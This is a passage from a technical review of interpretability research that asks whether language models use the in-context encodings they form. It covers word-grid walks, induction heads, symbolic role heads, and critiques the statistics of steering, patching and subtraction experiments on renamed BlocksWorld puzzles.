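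An experimenter could test directly whether QwQ-32B and its base model use the encoded information, without asking the base model to write a long continuation. Both models would receive the first 7,000 or so tokens of the same QwQ-32B trace, followed by a short description of a new state in the same naming and a request for one legal action. The experimenter would then check whether each model assigns higher probabilities to the legal actions among the four action words. Repeating the test with only the original prompt would show how much the trace helps, and asking about many different states would prevent a model from succeeding by copying a move from the trace. If QwQ-32B gained much more from the trace than its base model did, despite similar encodings, the difference would probably lie in how the models use the information. If both gained equally, the ability to produce the trace would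 be the better explanation for QwQ-32B's advantage.

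## Finding out whether such encodings do any work in simpler tasks

QwQ-32B's encodings of an action under different names become more alike, but so do those of its base model, which can't solve the puzzles. A model can therefore have such encodings without benefiting from them. Researchers have argued over the same problem in much smaller tasks, where they know every correct answer and can work out what a model should do if it relies on a given encoding.

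### Words on a grid

The planning study adapted its method from *ICLR*, by Core Francisco Park, Andrew Lee and colleagues. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. An imaginary walker starts on one word and keeps stepping to a neighbouring word. The prompt contains only the words visited, in order. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, has to continue with a neighbour of the last word, and its accuracy is the total probability it gives to that word's neighbours.

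For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states over its mentions among the last 50 words of the walk. They plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough steps, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this without relying on a picture, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbouring words move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its encodings and that this lets it predict well. The order of events is weak evidence for that, because a longer prompt could cause both changes separately.

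They considered whether the model might just copy neighbours from earlier in the walk. If it copied perfectly after seeing a word once, its accuracy after $l$ words drawn randomly from a set of $n$ would be $1 - ((n-1)/n)^l$. The measured accuracy rose slowly and then steeply, which didn't fit this formula or a version that required seeing the word twice. But a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable with repetition wouldn't fit either formula, so the mismatch rules out only the simplest kind of copying.

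Another of their experiments, which put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, is closer to the problem of misleading names. The two main directions of variation still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order. A word can evidently take on a new role while its old meaning dominates its encoding, so a model could treat "attack" as "pick up" in a puzzle while still encoding it mostly as a word about violence.

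### The objection from induction circuits

In a 2026 article for ICLR Blogposts, Andy Arditi argues that the model neither needs nor uses the grid. The argument starts from induction circuits, which combine two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. An induction head then attends to positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current word, and the circuit predicts the word there. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current word, so it is a correct answer.

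To test whether Llama-3.1-8B works like this, Arditi ranked its 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated random text. Disabling the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.40, and disabling the top 32 previous-token heads cut it to about 0.30. Disabling 32 random heads only cut it to about 0.85.

The two kinds of head affected the grid differently. It survived the loss of the induction heads, even though accuracy had more than halved, but disappeared without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's encoding with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, a word's encoding becomes a blend of itself and its neighbours:

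$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and a plot of the results showed the four-by-four grid.

The effect is easy to check on a smaller graph. Take four words in a line, A–B–C–D, with starting vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, which is roughly how random vectors behave in thousands of dimensions. A has one neighbour and B has two, so after mixing

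$$\tilde e_A = (1, 1, 0, 0), \quad \tilde e_B = (\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12, 0), \quad \tilde e_C = (0, \tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12), \quad \tilde e_D = (0, 0, 1, 1).$$

| Pair | Steps apart | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B and D | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A and D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

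All the words start equally far apart, and one round of averaging arranges them into a map of the graph. This calculation doesn't predict the next word, so such a map can appear in a system that doesn't use it.

Arditi points out some gaps in the account. Real attention heads transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it. Previous-token heads are also active from the first words of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only much later.

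Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible reason for the delay. They analysed a simplified model whose attention depends only on which words are present, and proved that each word's hidden states settle towards a fixed vector as the prompt gets longer. Over successive layers, these vectors take on the shape of the graph. The process needs many visits and many layers. It would also explain why words lose some of their original meaning in the prompt, since repeated averaging dilutes it. The theory makes it more plausible that the grid forms through mixing, but it doesn't address whether the model uses the grid.

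### What happens when the grid is removed

Jack Ransome tested that directly in a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026). Ransome repeated the experiment ten times with the same words in the same places, found three directions that captured most of the grid, and removed them from the hidden states. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

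Removing the grid also lowered accuracy when the top 32 previous-token heads were already disabled, from 28% to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that those heads are mostly responsible for the model's accuracy, as Arditi argued, but that they work partly through the grid.

This is good evidence that the model uses something in those three directions, but it may not be using the grid. The directions were chosen because the 16 words differ most along them. Removing them makes the words harder to tell apart, and an induction circuit has to tell "apple" from "sand" to find the right earlier occurrence. Removing random directions is a weak control, because three out of 4,096 would normally contain very little information about the words. A fairer control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't reflect their positions on the grid.

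Kowalyshyn et al. tried to tell whether the model uses a map or a look-up by giving it walks on two different graphs, a grid and a ring. They paired prompts from the two graphs that ended on the same word. They then replaced the hidden state at the final position in one run with the one from the other run, and measured how far the model's preference moved from one graph's neighbours to the other's. The preference moved 86% of the way at layer 26 of 32, and 99% at layer 30. High percentages are partly expected this late in the model, because by layer 30 the hidden state at the final position is almost the model's answer.

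The same intervention also favoured correct neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the altered prompt. This isn't strong evidence against copying, because the inserted state came from a run on the other graph, where the pair could have appeared and an induction circuit could already have retrieved the answer.

Their steering experiment avoids part of this problem. They calculated the average difference between grid and ring states from one set of prompts and added it to the hidden states in others. At the highest strength they tried, this moved the preference 45% of the way, while random vectors and vectors calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use some general information about which graph it is on. The vector was much less effective at promoting particular neighbours that the prompt hadn't shown, so the model probably still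 relies on remembered pairs for the details.

### Does the objection apply to renamed BlocksWorld?

Mixing neighbours can't by itself explain why, in the planning study, encodings of the same action pointed in similar directions under different names. Mixing arranges the words of one vocabulary relative to each other, but it can't make two unrelated vocabularies match. If the vectors for "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" have nothing in common with those for "illuminate", "silence" and "distill", blends of the first three will have nothing in common with blends of the others. Ransome found something similar in the word-grid task, where grids made from different words lay in almost unrelated parts of the hidden states.

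The text that all the namings share could provide a cue to the action that doesn't depend on its name. Every naming puts the same argument patterns around an action, with "from" between the two objects of stack and unstack. The Mystery prompt that Kharlapenko and colleagues print also lists "the following facts" that need to be true for one-object actions, but omits the word "facts" for two-object actions. Attention can mix this shared text into the hidden states, whatever the action is called.

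A small calculation shows how much similarity this could produce. Suppose that each action's encoding is the sum of two vectors of length 1, one for its name and one for the text around it. The name vectors are all unrelated. The text vector is $o$ for both one-object actions and $t$ for both two-object actions, in every naming. Centring the encodings, as the planning study did, leaves the pick up action with

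$$(\text{its name} - \text{average name}) + \tfrac12 (o - t).$$

The first part has a squared length of 0.75 and the second 0.5. Only the second part is shared between namings, so the similarity between "attack" and "illuminate" is $0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4$. The average similarity between different actions is −0.13. On a graph like those in the planning study, the same-action curve would therefore be well above the different-action curve, even though these encodings contain nothing about what the actions do.

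Comparing individual pairs would reveal the problem. In this example, "attack" is exactly as similar to "silence", which means put down, as it is to "illuminate", which means pick up. BlocksWorld therefore allows a useful check, because pick up and put down have the same grammar but opposite effects, as do stack and unstack. If "attack" is clearly closer to "illuminate" than to "silence", the number of objects can't be the whole explanation. The plots in the planning study, in which words clustered by action, suggest that the encodings would pass this check. But stack and unstack were closer to each other than to the other two actions, as we would expect if the encodings reflected shared grammar.

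Passing wouldn't exclude other patterns in the text. The rule for pick up always lists three required facts and one new one, while the rule for put down lists one and three. A stricter control would keep the grammar of every rule and change how the actions affect each other. For example, an experimenter could leave "attack" and "succumb" alone and rewrite the other two:

| Part of the rule | BlocksWorld | Control puzzle |
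|---|---|---|
| overcome x from y: must be true | province y; pain x | planet y; province x |
| overcome x from y: becomes true | harmony; province x; x craves y | harmony; pain x; x craves y |
| overcome x from y: becomes false | province y; pain x | planet y; province x |
| feast x from y: must be true | x craves y; province x; harmony | x craves y; pain x; harmony |
| feast x from y: becomes true | pain x; province y | province x; planet y |
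| feast x from y: becomes false | x craves y; province x; harmony | x craves y; pain x; harmony |

Each list has the same length as before and contains facts about the same objects. But in BlocksWorld, attacking an object makes it possible to overcome it, because "overcome" requires "pain". In the control, attacking an object makes it impossible to overcome it, because "attack" removes "province". The BlocksWorld pattern of alternately lifting and placing also disappears.

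A change to the rules can easily leave the puzzle the same. For example, exchanging "province" and "planet" everywhere in the rules for "overcome" and "feast" produces ordinary BlocksWorld with the words for "clear" and "on the table" exchanged, because the rules for "attack" and "succumb" treat those two facts identically.

The experimenter would write both puzzles in several vocabularies, choose starting states and goals that need plans of similar length, and collect encodings from traces of each. The experimenter would then compare the encodings of the words for "overcome" across two namings of BlocksWorld, and across BlocksWorld and the control. If the encodings are as similar across the two puzzles as across the two namings, they mostly reflect sentence patterns. If they are much less similar across the puzzles, they reflect the rules or their consequences. Some similarity should remain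 either way, because "attack" and "feast" use up "harmony" in both puzzles, and the other two actions restore it.

Even this control can't separate an action's role from the order in which actions appear in plans, because the order follows from the rules. Only an experiment that changes the encodings, or a task that can't be done without them, can show that the model uses them.

### Encodings that models fail to use

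Lepori and colleagues took the second approach. They gave four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2) random walks over words arranged in grids or lines. The models' encodings came to reflect the arrangement, as in the original study. The researchers then checked whether the models could use the encoded arrangement.

In the first experiment, the walk appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The models reliably continued with a neighbouring word when the walk was in the reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens came between the last word and the prediction. Their encodings reflected the arrangement equally well in both cases, or slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. An induction circuit would explain why the models still struggled there, because it looks up what followed the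 current token earlier, and after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer a word from the walk.

In the second experiment, the models had to apply the arrangement to a new task. After the walk, they saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and then had to complete the pair for a given word. On the four-by-four grid, with rules of one or two steps, they succeeded about 40% of the time at best. For one-step rules, that is little better than the 33% they would get by choosing any neighbour seen in the walk. That strategy would always fail for two-step rules, where the answer is never a neighbour, so the models did make some use of the arrangement.

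Some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. The models seem to struggle to carry the arrangement over from the walk to the examples, since the hidden states of the same words reflected it less accurately in the examples.

Reasoning models did only partly better when Lepori and colleagues tested two versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt described the grid, and when asked, they usually recognized that a walk came from a grid. Preventing them from reasoning at length consistently hurt the larger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but sometimes helped the smaller one, so written reasoning doesn't reliably help models use the arrangement.

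Worked examples of the whole task may help. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in four models and on three kinds of graph, encodings of the words in a prompt's instructions reflected the graph better when the prompt contained more demonstrations. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding completed examples, but their models still did poorly. The difference might come from the tasks or the models, but either way, a closer match between the encodings and the graph doesn't guarantee better answers.

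QwQ-32B's encodings may still be useful despite these failures. A renamed planning prompt states its rules, whereas a random walk leaves the model to infer the arrangement. QwQ-32B also writes its own reasoning trace, so its situation is closer to the condition in which the models predicted well. But simple look-up works best in that condition, so QwQ-32B's success may not depend on its encodings either.

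### Heads that represent roles

A task that can't be solved by copying pairs of words provides better evidence that models use abstract encodings. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B on three-word sequences with the pattern ABA, as in "lamp fig lamp", or ABB, as in "fig lamp lamp". The model received two complete examples and the first two words of a third, all made from randomly chosen words, and completed the third correctly 95% of the time. Since the words in the last sequence were new, the model couldn't recall what had followed them before.

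The researchers propose that the model does this in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and mark the third as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has that role in the unfinished sequence.

Their main experiment used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. Suppose the first prompt follows ABA and ends with "oak sea", and the second follows ABB and ends with "sea oak". The answer to both is "oak". The third word of each example is the same in both prompts, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. The researchers copied the early heads' output at those words from the second prompt into the first. If the copied output represents the word or the final answer, nothing should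 change. If it represents the role, the model should now treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "sea". The interventions moved the model's preference toward "sea", and the effect was concentrated in a fairly small number of heads.

Disabling the heads identified for any one of the three stages quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. The researchers had to disable almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The symbolic induction heads also overlapped little with ordinary induction heads, as the scores used to identify the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.13. Arditi's objection to the word grid therefore doesn't extend easily to this task.

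The abstraction is incomplete, because the early heads' outputs were mostly alike for words in the same role but still kept some information about the particular word. Yang, Campbell and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models reason better about some content than other content. It would also fit QwQ-32B's uneven results with different names for the same puzzle, although nobody has looked for these heads in that model.

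### Swapping roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, turned this kind of experiment into a measurement. They trained small models from scratch on a similar task, with a single example followed by two words to complete. To find a vector for each role, they averaged the hidden states at the example's third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets used the same words, so the two averages differ because of the pattern rather than the vocabulary. They then subtracted one role and added the other at that word, in every layer $\ell$ at once:

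$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}.$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the altered model gives exactly the answer that the other pattern requires. It ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the training data.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words | 0% |
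| Vocabulary of 100 words | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, with 10 patterns instead of 2 | 95% |
| Any word can be an A or a B | 98% |
| Each word is always an A or always a B | near 0% |

With only 200 examples, the models failed to learn the task. The models in the last row were nearly perfect on new problems in which each word kept its usual role, but swapping the role vectors had almost no effect. They had apparently learned which words were As and which were Bs, so they didn't need to work out roles from the pattern. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, models trained this way on a small vocabulary failed. A model can thus be highly accurate without using the encodings that an observer would expect.

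Varied training data mattered more than network design. Even a plain network without attention reached a 100% flip rate when its data were varied enough. Some models with small vocabularies first learned a solution that didn't depend on role vectors, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training.

Li and Webb's study is better evidence about how to test for role encodings than about which large models have them. Their models learned one narrow task, developed only the first of the three kinds of head found in Llama3-70B, and used a different method to apply the pattern to the new words. The variety of QwQ-32B's training data does not show that it must use role encodings.

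### Why a swap is better evidence than similarity

Researchers calculate similarity from averages that the model may never use. Swapping encodings changes the model's computation. If the model uses these encodings, it should then give the answer that would be correct with the roles reversed. A model that the swap had merely damaged would be unlikely to give that answer repeatedly.

A model could still flip its answer by chance. In Li and Webb's task, a damaged model might ignore the pattern and repeat one of the last two words at random, and half of its answers would count as flips. A rate of 98% is far above that, but a rate near 50% would be ambiguous. In a second task, their models had to remember which of two attributes belonged to which person, and the flip rate was 44% when every word had a fixed role in training. Without a control such as a random vector of the same length, it is hard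 to tell how much of that 44% comes from the models using role encodings.

The position of a swap also affects what it can show. Li and Webb changed the hidden states at a word before the unfinished sequence. A model processes text from left to right, so those states can't contain the answer, and the swap must work by changing how the model treats what comes later. A patch at the final word in a late layer, like the one in the grid-and-ring study, may simply insert the answer.

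A successful swap shows that a model uses an encoding, but not necessarily how. Park and colleagues had tried an early version in the word-grid task. They shifted the last word's encoding along the grid's two main directions until it matched another word's position, for example from "apple" to "bird". The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the second word 57% of the time, or 68% when they adjusted three directions, compared with 16% for a random vector. The model might have been reading its position from a map, but an induction circuit would give the same answers if the shift made it treat "apple" as "bird" and predict a word that had followed "bird" earlier.

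The tasks with ABA and ABB patterns avoid this ambiguity because the words to be completed are new, so the model has nothing to look up. The BlocksWorld prompt states every rule, so exchanging the encodings of "attack" and "succumb" might only make the model look up the wrong line. A swap in BlocksWorld should therefore use role vectors averaged over other namings.

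## Intervening on the encodings

Many studies find that a model's encodings are grouped in a meaningful way, but fewer test whether the model uses them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models coloured-grid puzzles that required inferring a transformation from examples. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar hidden states even when their rules were otherwise very different. The researchers call this evidence correlational and leave interventions to future work. Kharlapenko and colleagues intervened on QwQ-32B in three ways.

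| Intervention | Change at each mention of an action or predicate | Tokens | Layers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | mix in an encoding from 7,000 tokens | 1,500–2,500 | one of 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | random vectors |
| Patching | replace the hidden state with a cross-naming average | 2,000–4,000 | every layer up to a chosen one | averages for the wrong actions |
| Subtraction | subtract the encoding from 4,000 tokens | 2,000–4,000 | 10 to 20, or 10 to 30 | encodings of the wrong actions |

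### Steering with late encodings

If the encodings that form late in a trace help the model plan, supplying them early should raise its accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues took encodings from correctly solved puzzles and tested them on 100 other puzzles per naming. For each test puzzle, they reran QwQ-32B over the first 2,500 tokens of a trace it had already written, altered the hidden states at the mentions in the last 1,000 of those tokens, and let the model write the rest. The steered and unsteered runs therefore had the same text up to token 2,500.

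For a token $i$ that mentions action $a$, steering mixes the hidden state $h_i$ with a vector $v_a$ and then restores the original length:

$$h'_i = s\,h_i + (1-s)\,v_a, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h'_i\,\frac{\lVert h_i \rVert}{\lVert h'_i \rVert}.$$

The researchers set $s = 2/3$, which gave the vector a weight of one third. The vector was the action's centred encoding in the same naming, its average across namings, or random noise.

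In two dimensions, suppose $h_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v_a = (3, -2)$. The mixture is $(2, 2.67) + (1, -0.67) = (3, 2)$, which has length 3.61. Stretching it back to length 5 gives $(4.16, 2.77)$. The cosine similarity with $v_a$ rises from 0.06 to 0.38.

The effect depends on the length of $v_a$. If it were a tenth as long, $(0.3, -0.2)$, the similarity would rise only to 0.09. Centred encodings are differences between hidden states, so they may be much shorter than the states themselves. A weight of one third may then have little effect.

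Differences in length also complicate the comparison between types of vector. Averaging encodings across namings cancels the parts that differ, so the average is shorter than the individual encodings. If 14 encodings of equal length have a similarity of 0.3 with each other, their average is only 59% as long as each one. Kharlapenko and colleagues matched the random vectors to the length of the naming's own encodings, so the random vectors probably disturbed the model more than the cross-naming averages did. Random vectors as long as the averages would be a fairer control for the averages.

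The table gives the mean change in accuracy over 14 namings, leaving out the random strings. The last column converts it into puzzles.

| Layer | Vector | Mean gain, points | Standard error | One-sided p | Extra puzzles solved, of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | same naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0.042 | 22 |
| 20 | cross-naming average | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.044 | 25 |
| 20 | random | −0.36 | 1.08 | 0.627 | −5 |
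| 30 | same naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.313 | 9 |
| 30 | cross-naming average | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.139 | 19 |
| 40 | same naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.274 | 8 |
| 40 | cross-naming average | 1.43 | 0.64 | 0.021 | 20 |
| 50 | same naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.365 | 5 |
| 50 | cross-naming average | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.075 | 13 |

These gains are small. QwQ-32B's accuracy is 96% with the ordinary names and averages 25% across these namings, so a gain of 1.79 percentage points closes about 2.5% of the gap.

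That percentage doesn't measure how much the encodings contribute to the model's normal performance. The model forms them on its own by about 7,000 tokens, and steering only supplies them about 5,000 tokens sooner. A model that relied heavily on them might gain little from getting them early, though it should finish sooner. Comparing the lengths of successful traces with and without steering would therefore be a useful additional test.

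The cross-naming averages did better than the naming's own encodings at all four layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the useful part of an encoding doesn't depend on the name. The averages could also have done better because they contain less noise. An average over 14 namings draws on far more mentions than an encoding from one naming, especially a hard naming with few solved puzzles. Building both kinds of vector from the same number of mentions would separate the two explanations.

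The averages also include the naming that the researchers were steering, so the experiment doesn't test whether the vectors transfer to a naming that wasn't used to compute them. Excluding the steered naming from the average would fix this. The five later namings would be an even better test, because Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't use them in the steering experiments.

### Could the gains be chance?

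All the p-values in the table are one-sided, so only improvements count as evidence against chance. Kharlapenko and colleagues justify this by saying they predicted an improvement. But steering can easily harm a model, and a two-sided test would double the p-values. Only the cross-naming result at layer 40 would then stay below 0.05, at 0.042. The largest gain is 1.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 3.9.

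The researchers also tested eight combinations of layer and structured vector. With eight tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and none comes close. None is significant even under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives. All eight gains are positive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share the same unsteered baseline. If the model happened to do badly in the baseline runs, every condition would look like an improvement.

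Kharlapenko and colleagues chose the mixing weight by comparing several values at layer 20, where the largest mean gains also appeared. If they used the test puzzles for that comparison, the results at layer 20 are slightly too favourable. However, they chose a weight of 2/3 even though 4/5 gave a slightly larger gain, because the effect of 2/3 was more stable across namings.

Rerunning the model can also change its answers. QwQ-32B always wrote the most probable next token, which should produce the same text every time, but rounding errors can switch the order of two almost equally probable tokens and change the rest of the trace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Accuracy varied across processors and batch sizes with a standard deviation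 of up to 9% in the BF16 number format, but hardly varied in the more precise FP32 format.

Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge numerical instability in their software and say they used many namings to compensate. Running the unsteered baseline twice would show how large the instability is. If two identical runs typically differ by three points on a naming, a three-point difference between steered and unsteered runs is weak evidence that steering had an effect.

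### The gain of ten points

The study's opening figure shows accuracy on Mystery BlocksWorld rising from 33% to 43%. This result is for naming 1, which uses "attack" and "feast". Accuracy on this naming rose 10 points with its own encodings and 11 with the cross-naming averages. Each is the largest of the gains at layers 20, 30, 40 and 50.

Each accuracy figure comes from about 100 puzzles, so its standard error for this naming is nearly 5 points. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent, the difference in accuracy between them would have a standard error of about 7 points. The true uncertainty is smaller because both runs used the same puzzles.

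Choosing the best layer increases the apparent gain even when steering does nothing. At any one layer, the gains vary between namings with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The highest of four independent results with that spread is, on average, 3.6 points above their mean. The reported best-of-four gains average 3.9 points for the naming's own encodings and 4.0 for the cross-naming averages, compared with 0.8 and 1.4 when averaged over all four layers. The differences, about 3.1 and 2.6 points, are no larger than choosing the best layer would be expected to produce on its own.

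The best-of-four figures therefore don't show that some namings respond to steering more than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues may well be right to suggest that they do, but the spread between namings is about what chance would produce if steering changed the outcome of about 12% of puzzles, some for better and some for worse.

The gardening naming is perhaps more interesting than naming 1. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 14% with its own encodings. Accuracy near zero varies less by chance, so this 9-point rise is about 2.2 standard errors even if the two runs were independent, compared with about 1.5 for naming 1. But the result comes from the best of four layers and the most striking of several namings, so it needs repeating, which would take only a few hundred new puzzles.

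*RealControlBench* (2026) uses a cleaner procedure in its steering experiments on mathematics problems. It builds the steering vectors from 160 problems and uses 60 others to choose the layer and strength. It then tests these settings once on the remaining 280 problems and applies them unchanged to two other sets of problems. In BlocksWorld, an experimenter could choose the layer for each naming on half the puzzles and measure the gain on the other half. This would show whether the best layer really differs between namings.

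If the true gain is 1.79 points, detecting it with 80% probability in a two-sided test would take about 3,200 puzzles across the 14 namings, a little more than twice the number in the study. At about 16,000 tokens per trace, each condition would require about 51 million tokens, which is still practical.

### Gains from the wrong vectors

Steering with random vectors at layers 1 to 10 raised accuracy, even though random vectors contain no information about actions. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise in these layers weakens the words' everyday meanings, which would otherwise mislead the model. The invented words, such as "flixate", could test this explanation because they have no everyday meanings to weaken. Noise in the early layers therefore shouldn't raise accuracy on problems that use them. If it did, the gain would need another explanation, such as a baseline that was low by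 chance.

At layer 20, random vectors gave no gain, so the structured vectors seem to do something that noise doesn't. But the researchers compared each type of vector only with no steering, not with the other types. The cross-naming averages beat the random vectors by 2.15 points. If the errors were independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 1.45, which is too large to rule out chance. Calculating the difference separately for each naming would cancel the shared baseline and probably give a more precise estimate.

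In an exploratory experiment on fewer layers and namings, Kharlapenko and colleagues steered with encodings of the wrong actions. They applied one consistent permutation within each naming, so that mentions of pick up might receive the encoding of stack. The result depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 5, accuracy rose, as it did with noise.
- Between about layers 5 and 20, accuracy fell.
- From layer 30, accuracy rose again, by about as much as with the correct encodings.

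We would expect the fall in the middle layers if the model uses the encodings there. The fall is also good evidence that the correct encodings help at layer 20 for some reason other than being realistic hidden states.

The later rise is a problem for the claim because mixing in the wrong encodings should hurt if the model uses the encodings at layer 30 or above to tell the actions apart. Kharlapenko and colleagues propose that the encodings share structural components, which help even when assigned to the wrong action. But centring removes whatever all the actions have in common, so the encodings can't share a single helpful direction. They might still lie in the same small set of directions, and moving a hidden state into that set might help. The researchers say they can't fully explain the result.

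It also weakens the evidence from layer 40, where the cross-naming averages had their lowest p-value. The permutation experiment used each naming's own encodings, so nobody knows whether shuffled cross-naming averages would do as well at that layer as the correct ones. Any repeat of the experiment should include this control.

### Replacing the encodings with averages

Steering leaves most of each hidden state in place, including information about the word. Patching removes it. Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the hidden states at every mention of an action between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with

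$$r_{\text{symbolic}}[a] = m + s\,\bar r_a,$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the action's cross-naming average and $m$ is a mean over all the actions. They treated the predicates in the same way, with their own mean. If the model can plan with these vectors, it doesn't need the name-specific part of the hidden states, at least in that part of the trace.

They compared the correct vectors with the same vectors shuffled among the actions and predicates. Accuracy was consistently higher with the correct ones. This is a good control because both conditions erase the names and insert equally unnatural vectors, so they differ only in whether each vector matches its action or predicate.

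However, the researchers set $s$ to 10 and 20, which is surprising because they wanted the patches to be as close as possible to ordinary hidden states. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the overall mean is (2.5, 4.5), and the cross-naming averages for pick up and put down are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With $s = 1$, the patches are (4.5, 4.5) and (0.5, 4.5), with a similarity of 0.78. With $s = 10$, they are (22.5, 4.5) and (−17.5, 4.5), and their similarity falls to −0.90 because the difference between the two actions is now much larger than the overall mean.

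The definition of $m$ may explain the large scales. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe $m$ as the mean of the centred averages, but centred averages add up to zero, so $m$ would be zero. In that case, they would have needed a large $s$ just to give the patches a normal length, and the patches would have lacked everything that the actions' hidden states normally share. They may instead have used uncentred averages, which would make the patches exaggerate the differences between actions and slightly change what the result means.

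Kharlapenko and colleagues write that the averages can replace many of the original encodings with minimal loss of performance. Testing this claim requires comparing performance with the correct patches to performance with no patches. A large difference between correct and shuffled patches doesn't establish it, because the shuffled patches could be doing a lot of damage.

The paper reports the difference because the model kept reasonable accuracy even when a single vector replaced every action. For 2,000 tokens, the action words' own hidden states in the patched layers did not distinguish one action from another, yet the model still solved a fair number of puzzles. It could have relied on layers above the patched ones, the surrounding text, or the prompt. Most of the trace also remained after those tokens, so the model could mention the actions again with normal hidden states.

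The single vector would be a useful third condition. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares the effect of replacing a model component's output with output from another input to the effect of replacing it with zero. If output from another input does more damage, the component carries information that the model uses for the task. Likewise, if the model reads an action's role from the patched states, shuffled vectors should lower accuracy more than a single vector for all actions. If both lower it equally, the shuffled vectors probably do so only by removing information the model needed.

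### Subtracting the encodings

The third experiment ran in the opposite direction. Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted each action's centred encoding from the hidden states at its mentions:

$$h_i^\ell \leftarrow h_i^\ell - \tilde r_a^{\,\ell}.$$

They did this at successive layers $\ell$ from 10 upwards, again between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. For the control, they subtracted the encodings of the wrong actions, because subtracting random vectors did too little damage for a useful comparison.

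Subtracting the correct encodings lowered accuracy more than the control did, by 2.3 ± 0.99 points when the subtraction stopped at layer 20 and by 2.9 ± 1.06 points when it stopped at layer 30. If the margins are standard errors over the 14 namings, the larger difference has a two-sided p-value of about 0.017. It would remain significant after correcting for the two tests, which makes it the strongest statistical result of the three interventions.

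What the experiment removed is less clear. Centred encodings add up to zero, so subtracting one is the same as adding the other three:

$$-\tilde r_{\text{pick up}} = \tilde r_{\text{put down}} + \tilde r_{\text{stack}} + \tilde r_{\text{unstack}}.$$

The intervention therefore pushes "attack" towards the other actions as well as away from pick up. In the control, subtracting the encoding of put down from "attack" also adds the encodings of pick up, stack and unstack. This may slightly strengthen the correct encoding, so the control could do less harm than a neutral disturbance of the same size, which could explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

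Repeating the subtraction at many layers also makes it much stronger. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so anything removed at layer 10 is still missing at layer 11. If the encoding is similar from layer to layer and the model doesn't restore it, subtracting it 11 times leaves it reversed and ten times as strong. Proper removal would set that part of the hidden state to zero at each layer.

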